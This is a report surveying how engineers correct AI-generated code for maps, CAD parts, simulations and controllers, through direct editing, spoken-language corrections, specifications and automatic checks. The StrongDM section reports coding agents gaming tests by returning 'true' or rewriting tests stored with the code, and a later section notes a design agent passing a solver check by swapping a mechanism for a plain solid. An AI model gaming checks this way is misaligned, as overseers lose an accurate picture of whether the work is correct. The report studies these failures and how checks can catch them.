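Adding prompts to cartokit did not make people faster and may have slowed them down, though the difference between the two versions is too uncertain to tell. The gap between either version and Copilot is much larger than chance would explain.

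When participants had both methods, 181 of their 2,946 edits (6.14%) came from prompts. They typed 55 prompts in total, about 2% of their actions. Most already knew how to make the change with the mouse, and one said that prompting "didn't feel faster". They used prompts mainly for repetitive work, such as styling one map layer by hand and asking the model to style another to match. In one such case the model left three settings wrong, and the participant corrected them with the mouse. Ten of the 18 participants gave up on prompts after failures, some after a single one.

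The controls also helped people check the model's work. One participant asked for the data in steps of 0.25 and saw from the settings panel that the model had switched to a different method of dividing it. But another participant asked for a map coloured by the Democratic lead, and the model used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible and the participant missed the mistake. The system's safeguards all worked as designed but didn't catch it, because the edit was valid and the map matched the program.

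With Copilot, a single prompt could undo earlier progress. One experienced programmer had both sets of data on the map, asked to change the size and colour, and got a program that ran out of memory. "I felt like I had no control of what was going on," the participant said afterwards. For more than half of the participants, Copilot's code at some point produced no visible output, and the inexperienced programmers could then do little except tell it that the map was missing.

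These results favour direct manipulation, but the comparison with Copilot is not a fair test of today's agents. The developers of cartokit designed it for this kind of map, whereas Copilot is a general tool, and participants had to copy its code into another program to see the result. An agent that runs its own code can detect a missing map and try again. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same three tasks to Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It finished two without help and the third after two corrections from a researcher. The tasks took between 6 minutes 36 seconds and 20 minutes 36 seconds, excluding the time a person would need to write the request. A new study with such an agent would probably find a much smaller gap in task completion.

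The preference for the mouse may also shrink as models become faster and fail less often. It may depend on the users too, since all 18 had worked with mapping or drawing software. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the pattern appears only in fields with mature graphical tools, such as CAD. The result therefore applies more readily to a mechanical engineer who uses SolidWorks than to a control engineer who writes Python.

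A small study of three-dimensional shapes in *InstructMesh* (2026) found a more even split. Its 12 participants edited AI-generated meshes with sliders and with typed requests. Six preferred sliders and six preferred typed requests, but all 12 wanted both. They rated typed requests as taking slightly less effort and sliders as slightly more accurate. They tended to see typed requests as suited to large changes and sliders as suited to small corrections, and moving a hole in the block is a small correction.

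### Editors for generated CAD programs

An editor for CAD has to handle clicks on faces and edges as well as drags. Mathur, Pirron and Zufferey (2020), in *Interactive Programming for Parametric CAD*, show that the open-source graphical package FreeCAD stores a clicked edge under a name such as `Edge10`, which may refer to a different edge after the part changes. They built the same end cap for a rod in FreeCAD, Autodesk Fusion 360 and OnShape, rounded one edge, and then changed the size of the base. The three packages produced three different shapes, and none was the intended one.

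Their own tool links the model displayed in FreeCAD to a CadQuery program. When the user clicks on a face, the tool writes a selector, which is a rule for identifying that face in the code. It favors short rules that are likely to keep working when the dimensions change. On a plate with Braille dots, clicking one dot produces a rule that selects all the dots made in the same step. In a user study, people worked faster and more accurately with this tool than with code alone.

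A click still gives the tool only one example of what the user wants. When the user clicks on the top of a cylinder to add the neck of a bottle, the tool writes `faces(">Z")`. A click on the top of the block would presumably give the same selector, which would pick the wrong face after someone added a boss. The engineer would find this out only by reading the selector or by changing the part to test it.

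Zoo Design Studio, a commercial CAD program, stores each part as text in a language called KCL. Zoo designed every point-and-click action to operate on that text, so that code and mouse edits stay linked. Zoo's documentation page *Code Editor* calls the code the "source of truth". According to Zoo, an engineer can rename variables or reorganise the code by hand and still use the mouse afterwards, and a colleague can review the changes as a text diff. One customer quoted in Zoo's *The AI-native engineering platform* drafts a part with the program's AI agent, Zookeeper, and then fixes its parameters in KCL. These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't measure how well engineers correct faults this way.

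FluidCAD takes a similar approach with JavaScript, though only some operations work with the mouse. A script can refer to `e.startEdges()`, the edges where an extrusion began, which avoids some of the trouble with selectors. VibeCAD separates the agent's work from the engineer's. A panel inside FreeCAD shows the agent's draft beside the current model, and the engineer accepts or rejects it. The engineer can then edit a working copy by hand, and the software checks the copy before publishing it as a new revision.

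Some AI systems generate only a mesh, which has no program to edit. *CADFit* (Nehme, Whalen and Ahmed, 2026) describes a way to recover one. The software finds flat outlines in the mesh and tries turning each into a solid by extruding or spinning it. It builds a CadQuery program from the operations that most improve the overlap with the mesh, then removes any that are unnecessary. It then compares the result with the mesh and repeats the process on whatever is missing or left over.

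The same group developed CADStudio, an open-source editor that imports the recovered code and displays it as a feature tree, the editable list of modelling steps that engineers know from SolidWorks and similar packages. MIT's *AI-guided optimization tool makes product design faster and more accessible* presents this as a way to modify scanned parts or STL files from suppliers without rebuilding the models by hand, which can take hours or days.

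A feature tree can show only the relations in the program. CADFit searches for the best overlap with the mesh, and a hole placed at 8 overlaps just as well as one placed at L − e. An engineer who recovered the block from its STL file would probably have to add that relation before lengthening the block.

### Edits that the designers did not foresee

An interface offers only the edits that its designers thought of. Chugh writes that graphical tools present "insurmountable walls" when a feature is missing, and the newer systems have the same problem. In the editor by Cascaval and colleagues, dragging can move a shape's points but not add any, so a user can't add a third hole to the block by dragging. Some of the map makers asked cartokit to combine data from separate layers, which its edit language could not express. When GPT-5 can't translate a request into valid edits, it returns an entry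 called "unknown" and the map doesn't change.

The usual answer is that users can still edit the code directly. In one example from Cascaval and colleagues, the user edits the code to give a chandelier a sixth bulb, then goes back to the mouse to widen the base. This works well for people who can write code, but those who most need a graphical editor often can't.

An agent could write the missing code for experts, but that may make the visual editor less useful. Ziegler and colleagues expect that if a model can rewrite the program without restriction, it will add loops and conditions that don't match any control on the screen. Experts could then edit less and less of the program with the mouse. Zoo says that hand-edited code stays editable with the mouse, which is encouraging, but the edits it mentions are better names and new abstractions, and an agent may make much larger changes.

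Experts can also extend the interface. Mayer and colleagues let them define how an action changes the program, and use this to add a button that inserts a row in the table of states. An engineering firm could add a button that places a screw hole at the firm's standard distance from the edge. This is worth the effort for a family of similar parts, but less so for a part the firm will make once.

Some engineering code has no visible result to edit. If a controller needs a rule that stops the motor when a sensor fails, the engineer can't create it by dragging part of a plot of a normal run. Someone has to write the rule in code or describe it in words.

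## The view that experts should correct in words and let the agent rewrite

An engineer can ask an agent in one sentence for a rule that stops a motor when a sensor fails, without knowing where in the controller program the rule belongs. Supporters of this view think this is the right division of work because the expert knows what the machine has to do, and the agent can write the code much faster than a person can type it.

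One sentence can also correct many places in the code. "Write every length in millimetres" covers all eight changes that an engineer would otherwise have to make by hand in the original block program. A rule such as "leave at least 2 cm of plastic around every hole" also applies to holes that the agent adds later.

To correct an agent in words, experts can comment on the finished result, approve or change a plan before the agent writes the code, or maintain a written specification from which the agent regenerates the code.

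### Who decides what in real sessions

Many people who use coding agents already divide the work roughly like this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's own product, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

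The model also rated how well users knew the subject of their task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catch the case it handles wrongly. On the strictest measure, a session succeeded if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. After accounting for differences in the kind and value of the work, novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still met the standard.

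Working as a programmer made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% met the standard when the user had a software job, compared with 29% when the user did not.

This is encouraging for a mechanical engineer who can't read Python, but the ratings of expertise and success are not independent. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so it may have rated some users as novices because their sessions went badly. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The study shows how users divide the work with the agent, but it doesn't compare users who described their corrections in words with users who edited the code, so it can't show whether a different division would work better.

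### Commenting on the result

To comment on a result, an expert looks at the finished part and types what is wrong with it. The three comments on the Honda toy car show the strengths and weaknesses of this approach.

In the first comment, the user told the agent to make the wheels parallel to the XZ plane instead of the XY plane. The user didn't have to find the lines that drew the wheels, and the name of a plane has only one meaning in CAD. The comment seems to have worked, since the user didn't mention the problem again. The correction was necessary even though the agent's standing instructions used a toy car's wheels as their example of something to draw on an upright plane.

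Next, the user reported that the wheels were asymmetric and told the agent to extrude them in both directions. Anyone could see the fault, but someone who had never used CAD would not know to give that modelling instruction.

That instruction may have doubled the width of the wheels, which the user next asked the agent to halve. The original description specified wheels 1 cm wide, and in CadQuery, extruding an outline by 1 cm in both directions produces a solid 2 cm thick. This is a guess, because Ocker and colleagues print the code only for the block. If it is right, the agent did what the user asked but also changed a dimension the user hadn't mentioned. "Make the wheels 1 cm wide" would have been a safer correction, because its meaning doesn't depend on their current width.

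More comments don't always bring the part closer to what the user wants. Ocker and colleagues warn that extra rounds add faulty examples to the text the model works from, which can stop it from reaching a correct version. Their system also doesn't update the specification after a comment, so anyone who later regenerated the car from the specification alone would lose all three corrections.

In a newer system, *DeciCAD* (2026), the user can interrupt the agent or add a request at any point, and the agent continues from the current state of the CAD model instead of starting again. With FreeCAD, the result is an ordinary document that includes the sketch and modelling steps, so the engineer can still edit it by hand.

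### How well agents respond over several turns

The largest differences between agents may appear only after a few comments. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks from 42 software projects. A language model played the user and revealed information a little at a time. In 22 of the tasks, the user also raised a second, related bug after the first fix. The simulated users didn't change their minds about what they wanted.

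The users were not always clear or correct. One might open with "Exported dates are one day early", and another with "The export looks off". Either might then blame the wrong part of the program. Wu and colleagues took the frequency of these styles, and how people switch between them, from 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. After each turn, tests checked that the bug was gone and that everything that had worked before still worked.

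| Model | Solved after 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 4 turns | After 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

The scores after one turn are low partly by design, because the opening request leaves out useful information and doesn't mention the second bug. Still, GPT-6-Astra went from the lowest score in this table to the highest, which a test with a single request would not have shown.

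Unclear comments did less harm than one might expect. On the 50 tasks with only one bug, Wu and colleagues repeated the test for four agents with a user who always described the problem clearly and suspected the right cause. They scored each session from 0 to 1, with more credit for a faster fix. If the limit is K turns and the agent succeeds after k, the score is

(K + 1 − k) / K

so a fix on the second of five turns earns 0.8. GPT-6-Astra averaged 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the more realistic one. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 0.688 and 0.668, and Kimi-K3 actually did better with the realistic user.

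The simulator used the test results to choose each user comment, so it always detected when something was still wrong, whereas an engineer looking at a plausible picture of the block may not realise that the holes are in the wrong place. The scores of Wu and colleagues therefore show how well agents act on corrections when someone makes them.

### Approving decisions before the agent writes the code

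A mistake in the plan is easier to correct before the agent has built anything on it. The Honda agent writes a numbered plan for each part but doesn't ask the user to approve it. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for structural engineers that stops for the user at four points.

The system estimates how likely a structure is to fail when its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. In one example, a slender steel column buckles if the load on it exceeds a critical value. With E for the stiffness of the steel, I for a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending, L for the length and P for the load, the safety margin is

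g = π²EI/L² − P

and the column fails when g is zero or less. The user gives a probability distribution for each of the four quantities in ordinary language. The system then calculates the probability of failure, P_f, and converts it to a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher β means a safer structure. For this column, β was 2.66, or about one failure in 258, which is below the European target of 3.8.

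Specialists have several ways to calculate P_f. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary between safety and failure with a flat one near the most likely point of failure. It is fast, but it can be badly wrong if the boundary is strongly curved. Monte Carlo simulation draws random values and counts the failures, but it needs a very large number of draws when failures are rare. More advanced sampling methods concentrate on the rare cases.

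| When the system stops | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| The problem statement is incomplete or ambiguous | The missing facts, such as the distribution of a load |
| An agent has recommended a type of method | Whether to accept it or switch to FORM, Monte Carlo or advanced sampling |
| The user has confirmed advanced sampling | Which of the advanced methods to use |
| A first result from FORM is ready | Whether to refine it with a more accurate method |

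At any of these points, the user can ask for an explanation and then return to the same decision.

Jeon and colleagues ask about decisions instead of code because they want engineers without advanced training in reliability to be able to steer the analysis. The code also contains little to correct, because the agent writes a short script that passes the problem to solvers the team had already written and validated. The language model never produces the final numbers. An expert who wants more detail can open a panel showing the extracted problem, the chosen method, the code and the results.

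In tests on 20 problems, every script ran, and the median error in P_f was 3.8%. When a model from the same family answered the questions without running any code, the median error was 76.6%.

In the worst result, for a bridge girder, the system chose FORM and reported a β of 3.03, when the correct value was about 2.00. It therefore put the probability of failure at 0.12% instead of 2.3%, about 19 times too low. The error came from the decision to use FORM for a strongly curved boundary, so someone who read only the script could have approved it.

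The system asks the user to confirm this choice. A specialist might have switched to Monte Carlo, but the less experienced engineers the system is meant for would probably have accepted the recommendation. The tests ran without expert intervention, so they don't show how often people would catch such a mistake, or whether the offer to refine the result would have helped.

Approval also has little value if the agent can skip it. Jeon and colleagues build the stops into the software that runs the agents. In the workflow that *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines, most controls are instructions that the agent is asked to follow. The software enforces only the reviewing agent's list of read-only tools.

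### Maintaining a specification and regenerating the code

In the most ambitious version of this view, the specification is the main document, and the agent regenerates the code whenever the specification changes. Programmers call this spec-driven development, but they use the name for several practices. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three of them. In "spec-first" work, people write a specification for one task and may then discard it. In "spec-anchored" work, they keep it for later changes. In "spec-as-source" work, they edit only the specification, never the code. Tessl, one of the tools Böckeler tried, starts generated files with a warning not to edit them.

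The engineer would keep a short text with the block's dimensions and the sentence "leave 2 cm of material between the rim of each hole and the nearest edge". To correct the part, they would change that text and have the agent rewrite the program.

This view has prominent supporters. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) advises teams to agree on a specification first and then use AI to speed up the work, and its *Engineering the Frontier Firm* describes teams inside the company that do so. In ShiftMag's *The Real Source of Truth Is No Longer Code*, a developer of Codeplain, a tool that generates code from specifications, argues that when a change to an outside system breaks a connection to it, the repair is usually a very small edit to the specification, followed by regeneration. This is a vendor's account, but anyone who maintains many such connections will recognize the situation.

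Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, argues that reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of generated code. He gave Claude Code a 926-word description of a simple coding agent. Claude Code wrote a working agent from it, and that agent wrote another from the same description. Monperrus checked both programs against the text by hand. He recommends keeping a specification below 1,500 words and leaving out data structures and libraries, so that it describes what the program does but not how. He acknowledges that his example was simple and that much longer specifications may contain contradictions.

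In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) would include requirements, rules that must always hold, interfaces, tests and performance goals in the specification. In one experiment, an AI model used the same specification to write ten separate programs that decide whether to grant a request for access. The programs were in a low-level language that few people would want to read. All ten passed a set of fixed cases and 1,000 random requests, which suggests a small, precise specification can produce consistent behaviour.

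Older tools already let people work this way. Developers using GeneXus, a business software tool, maintained a description of the data and rules and didn't read the code generated from it. But GeneXus always generated the same program from the same description. Di Santi notes that an AI model can depart from the specification without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the code, and that the specification itself may omit something important.

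In everyday practice, the benefits are less clear than in the advocates' accounts. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, read online discussions and examined 266 active software projects for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). Most interviewees found agents more reliable with a specification, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One team found that the approach used two to three times as many tokens as direct requests and took about twice as long, but couldn't prove that it produced better code.

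Most people who used these tools but didn't make them read only part of the specifications or had other agents review them. That weakens the proposal to review specifications instead of code. Böckeler found the documents repetitive and would "rather review code than all these markdown files". One tool turned a small bug into a document with 16 acceptance criteria.

The documents also contain more code than Monperrus would like. An AI model classified a sample of 1,000 specification files, and an estimated 77.6% contained technical detail about how to build the software. A mechanical engineer could approve the sentence about material around the holes, but not a specification full of class names and library versions.

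Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit may come from thinking through the goal before handing over the work. If so, an engineer could get much of that benefit from a short conversation with the agent about the block, without maintaining a specification for years.

### Ambiguous words and unwanted changes

Wording that looks exact can still be ambiguous, as with the block's "2cm away from the closest edge". An agent that regenerates the block could measure to the centre of each hole today and to the rim after a model update, and both programs would satisfy the specification.

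Böckeler saw this kind of variation when generating code several times from one Tessl specification. Making the text more specific made the results more repeatable. For the block, the engineer could write that the distance from the edge to a hole's centre is the gap plus half the diameter. That instruction is unambiguous, but it is the formula `e = gap + d / 2` in English, and writing it takes the same understanding as correcting the code.

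Monperrus suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two independent models and comparing the results. Any difference points to an ambiguity. This would expose the problem with the block if one model measured to the rim and the other to the centre. If both measured to the centre, their results would match even if the part was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar risk when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, because a single misunderstanding can affect all three.

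A rewrite can also damage code that was already correct, as some of the map makers found when one prompt to Copilot undid their progress. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) tested for this by giving eight models 300 existing CAD parts, each with a requested change. They used hidden measurements to check that the change was correct and that other specified features had stayed the same. The models passed 59.3% to 72.3% of the time.

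On parts from one of the two collections, the models passed 247 of 248 attempts when the part's history only created a single solid, but 40.2–45.8% of attempts when the history joined solids, cut into them or created several. The block with two holes is of the harder kind because the holes cut into an existing solid.

The models in that test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much weaker than today's, and each had only one attempt. But even the best system in the more recent tests by Chen and colleagues earned less than half the credit when it had to build a part and then modify it.

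Small losses can also accumulate over many requests. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make 20 successive edits to documents from 52 fields. Every edit had an opposite, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again, so a faultless model would have restored the original. The three best models, all since superseded, lost an average of 25% of the content. Python files were the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them. Repeated requests may therefore be safer for CadQuery programs than for most engineering documents, although the test didn't measure the shapes such programs build.

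Editing the existing program is probably safer than generating a new one. In tests by Singh and colleagues, 1,071 attempts succeeded only at changing a supplied part, while 231 succeeded only at building the part from scratch, though the two tasks had different checks. Editing also lets an engineer who reads code use the diff to see what else the agent changed. An engineer who doesn't has to inspect the whole part again or have software measure it.

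## The view that automatic checks should replace reading and editing

Supporters of automatic checks want software to inspect every rewritten part, even when the engineer can read code. People would decide what the part, simulation or controller must do, and the agent would revise its code until the checks passed, without anyone reading it.

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can use a firm's computer systems, has taken this view further than most. Justin McCarthy, then its chief technology officer, founded a team of three in July 2025 to try it. The team's two rules, published in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), are that people must not write code and must not review it.

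McCarthy argues that until late 2024, agents working on a program for a long time added mistakes faster than they removed them, and the program eventually collapsed. With the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, long runs began to make programs more correct. If McCarthy is right, a person who stops to read or edit the code mostly slows the agent down, and could do more good by improving the checks that show the agent what is still wrong.

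### How StrongDM tests code that nobody reads

The team got little done until it added tests, and then the agent began to cheat to pass them. One shortcut was `return true`, which makes a piece of code return "yes" for every input. In access software, this would pass a test that only checks whether an authorised user can get in, but it would also let in every intruder. An agent can also rewrite a test that is stored with the code.

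McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code base. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. He stresses that the coding agents can't see the scenarios, so they can't write code just to pass them.

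A language model judges the results. Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents and may behave differently on each run, so a single pass or fail means little. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the software goes through 40 scenarios five times each. If it fails every time in one scenario, such as removing a dismissed employee's access, and works in all the others, satisfaction is still 97.5%.

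The software also has to work with outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, which limit how often a program may call them. StrongDM's agents built working copies of six of these services. According to Willison, the agents worked largely from each service's public documentation, and the team checked the copies against the standard code libraries that other programs use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees requested access to the simulated systems day and night. McCarthy reports running thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

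A copy is only useful where it behaves like the original. If the real Slack differs from its documentation in a way the libraries don't reveal, the software can pass every scenario and still fail in use. Engineers have the same problem with a simulated motor whose friction is too low.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has "room for improvement". Willison puts that amount at about $20,000 a month. He was impressed by the copied services but called security software the last thing one would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible for how such code behaves.

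McCarthy gives no defect rate and no comparison with code that people had reviewed. AI Engineer's *Software factories* therefore describes the account as one way to divide the work of assessment, "not a demonstrated universal improvement in delivery quality".

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, a month after McCarthy published the rules (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to a speaker profile on the conference site Sched. *Build your company's software factory*, on what appears to be the same company's website, gives people a larger role than the StrongDM rules did, promising to train a client's own experts as "owners, not spectators".

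*Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes a similar open-source system, whose agents reproduce reported bugs, write and test fixes, and review changes, sometimes working for hours without help. The Strands team uses it for much of its daily engineering. People may still review the agents' changes, however, so the team isn't necessarily following StrongDM's second rule.

### Feedback from geometry and solver tools

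For a CAD part, geometry software can do much of what scenarios do for access software. Take the block with two holes, and suppose the engineer wants at least 2 cm of material around each. For a block of length L and width W, with a hole of diameter d centred at (x, y), the material between the rim and the nearest edge is

m = min(x, L − x, y, W − y) − d/2

For the agent's hole at (8, 2), m = 2 − 1 = 1. The software would report 1 cm where 2 cm is required, the agent would move the hole to (7, 3), and the next measurement would be 2 cm. The engineer would not need to open the program.

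Son, Park and colleagues tested a much more demanding version of this loop in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (May 2026). They collected 50 engineering briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies, from patents, supplier datasheets, standards and student competitions. One brief was for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, with limits on the diameter of the main tubes, the stress in them, how far the frame may bend at the driver's helmet, and how close it may come to buckling when the vehicle rolls over.

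The agent can begin with a blueprint, a structured plan that sets dimensions, connecting faces and load paths, before it writes a CadQuery program and exports a STEP file. On request, the software renders the assembly in 21 views, including close-up and see-through ones, and supplies measured dimensions and hole positions. The Honda system provided seven views without measurements.

When the agent submits a design, a separate program divides it into small elements and calculates how it bends, vibrates and buckles under load. This is finite element analysis, which engineers routinely use on their own designs. The agent receives a report of the failed requirements and revises its own program. It can't see or change the files that define the test.

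Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted all 50 briefs. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. After one round of feedback, the average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points, but only one of the 400 revised designs met them all.

Longer loops did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 38.8% of requirements on average after two attempts, in about ten minutes per design, and 60.5% in the longest run, with up to ten attempts and 68 minutes per design. Nine of the 50 designs in that run passed outright. Son and colleagues also gave the agent better information along the way, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. The score jumped when the agent first received the pictures and again after the sixth attempt, when the reports began to include how far the design had missed each requirement and under which load.

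More views did not always help. On a separate set of assemblies, GPT-5.5's designs matched the overall extent of the correct designs about as well with seven views as with 21.

The nine designs that passed also need closer review. In one, the agent made a real repair by bracing a slender steel column so that it could carry its load. In three others, the structure was already mostly sound, and the agent mainly had to supply labels or mass data in the format the checker required. A launcher passed after the agent replaced its detailed mechanism with a simpler solid body. The solver could confirm that this body was strong enough, but a person would still want to know whether it worked as a launcher.

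Today's models are stronger than GPT-5.5, so the pass rate is probably out of date. The difference between meeting a requirement and producing a useful part will probably last longer, because it depends on the requirements as well as the model.

The definition of success matters even more for simulation scripts. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 50 simple structural problems, such as beams and plates, and ran each three times. Without repair, 69% of runs were completed. This rose to 93% when the agent could read the solver's error log and rewrite the script, with up to three forced retries. But a run counted as completed if it produced at least one picture of the results, whatever the picture showed. Two people also scored the results without knowing which method had produced them, and one rater's average rose from 2.74 to 3.59 out of 4. The repairs therefore improved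 quality too, which the completion rate alone could not have shown.

### Simulations that run and give the wrong answer

A factory simulation can run and still be far from correct. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) asked AI agents to build discrete-event simulations of production lines. These simulations jump from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, and engineers use them to decide how many machines, workers and storage spaces a plant needs.

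The main runs used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and a second set used the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each agent received a short description of a line and built a model of it without help in SimuLean, the researchers' own simulator. Every model then had to build and complete a short run without an error, stall or deadlock.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had set a stricter test before the main runs. They wrote a correct reference model for each of the 18 tasks and ran it and the agent's model 100 times each. Output and machine use had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%. The entire 90% confidence interval for the relative difference had to lie within the margin, so an output difference of 3% ± 1% would pass, but 3% ± 4% would fail.

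Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%), typically in about two minutes and for about a dollar. Across all the main experiments, which included Sonnet and some runs with tools removed, 207 of 243 attempts were valid. Of the 36 that failed, six ran out of their token allowance, and the other 30 passed the build-and-run check but gave wrong answers.

| Fault in the model | Attempts | Flagged by later checks on behaviour |
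|---|---|---|
| Counted an operator as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Doubled demand that had already doubled | 9 | 0 |
| Used the wrong time unit | 3 | 1 |
| Added a priority rule nobody had asked for | 2 | 0 |
| Handled forklift work differently from the description | 1 | 0 |

The break error shows why these faults are hard to see. The agent stopped the machines for the break but left the operator attached to a half-finished part. The line's output was correct, but the model showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. A manager might have hired someone because of that number.

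The last column comes from eight checks that Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote afterwards. Some apply to almost any factory, such as the check that in steady operation the average number of parts waiting should equal their arrival rate times their average wait. Another check, that no operator works at a stopped station, caught all 15 break errors without a false alarm. The checks flagged one unit error by luck, because a queue had not settled during the short run. Together they also flagged 21 of the 207 valid models. They might do worse on new faults, since their designers already knew which faults to look for.

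A clearer description might have prevented the break error, the most common mistake. When Opus wrote six of the models in ordinary Python, all 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean. All three SimuLean failures were break errors, which the Python instructions nearly ruled out by defining "busy" as working on a part. The Python version was also cheaper, so SimuLean's advantage is that a plant engineer can inspect the model in three dimensions without reading code.

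Comparing independent models can reveal an expert's mistake. The agents rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop for offshore wind foundations. Three Python models gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, but the published model gave 4.84. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira traced the difference to the published model, which reserved the wrong overhead crane for one step. After they corrected the model and the description, the corrected version gave 4.98 days, and nine new agent-built models came within 0.4% of it. A Python model cost about $2, so building several is affordable for an important decision.

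However, models can agree and still be wrong. In the task where demand had already doubled, all nine attempts by two different models doubled it again, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

### Model checkers and proofs

Controller programs allow a stronger check than a trial run. A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machines many times a second. A syntax checker finds code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and a compiler finds further errors as it translates the program for the controller. A model checker then checks every state that a model of the program can reach against a stated rule.

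Suppose the rule is "if the sensor reports a fault, the motor is off by the next cycle". A test engineer might trigger a fault while the motor is running and see the motor stop. A model checker would also find the case where an operator presses the start button in the same cycle as the fault, and return the exact sequence of events, which the agent can use to repair the program.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite an early result in which adding all three tools to a language model raised its success rate on such programs from 47% to 72%. They also cite reports of further gains from newer systems in which agents work with verification tools. The 72% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the tools can still rule out every violation of the rule within the model they check, which a better language model can't do by itself.

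A formal proof goes further and can cover infinitely many cases. In the corrected program for the block, the second hole is centred at x = L − e, with e = gap + d/2. The material between its rim and the end of the block is therefore

L − (L − e) − d/2 = e − d/2 = gap

The proof covers every length, diameter and gap, whereas a test of ten blocks covers only those ten. If a computer has checked the proof, nobody needs to test more sizes to see whether the formula leaves the right amount of material at the end.

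Someone still has to decide whether that was the right thing to prove. With `e = gap`, an equally short proof shows that the distance from the end to the centre of the hole always equals the gap. Both proofs are correct, but neither shows what the user meant by "2cm away from the closest edge".

A true statement can also leave out something obvious. If the block is 6 cm long and 6 cm wide, with 2 cm holes and a 2 cm gap, then e is 3 and both holes are centred at (3, 3). The material is exactly as promised, but the block has one hole. To exclude this, the engineer would have to add that the holes must not touch:

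√((L − 2e)² + (W − 2e)²) > d

The motor rule has similar gaps. A program that never starts the motor satisfies it, and so does one that keeps the motor running when the sensor sticks at its last reading and reports no fault. The proof also depends on assumptions about the machine, such as how quickly a relay opens, which someone who knows the equipment has to judge.

### Requirements that nobody stated

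Critics of this view argue that checks cover only what someone thought to state. For example, a check that measures the material around each hole would pass a block with no holes, because no hole breaks the rule. It would also pass the corrected block if someone lengthened it to 14 cm but left the second hole at (7, 3), which would then be halfway along one side instead of in a corner. An engineer looking at either block would notice the mistake at once.

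Supporters can reply that the list of checks grows. Once somebody notices the missing holes, they can add a check that counts the holes in every later version, whereas a human reviewer has to remember to look each time. An engineer who doesn't program can state such a requirement in ordinary words. Reviewers who read the code also miss faults. StrongDM's judge is a language model, so it might flag something that no scenario explicitly forbids.

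The reply is persuasive for products that a company makes or updates for years, because each new check saves many times the work of writing it. It is weaker for a part made only once, or for a fault that causes harm the first time it occurs. It also assumes that someone will notice the fault. The doubled demand in the factory model produced no error or strange picture, and only a person who knew the intended demand could have caught it.

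Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest asking the agent to list the ambiguities in a request before it builds anything, but they did not test this. Nobody could answer questions during their sessions, and the agents made assumptions and reported them. An expert could read that list of assumptions much faster than the code, though it would include only the assumptions the agent recognised it was making.

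### Passing the tests and being accepted

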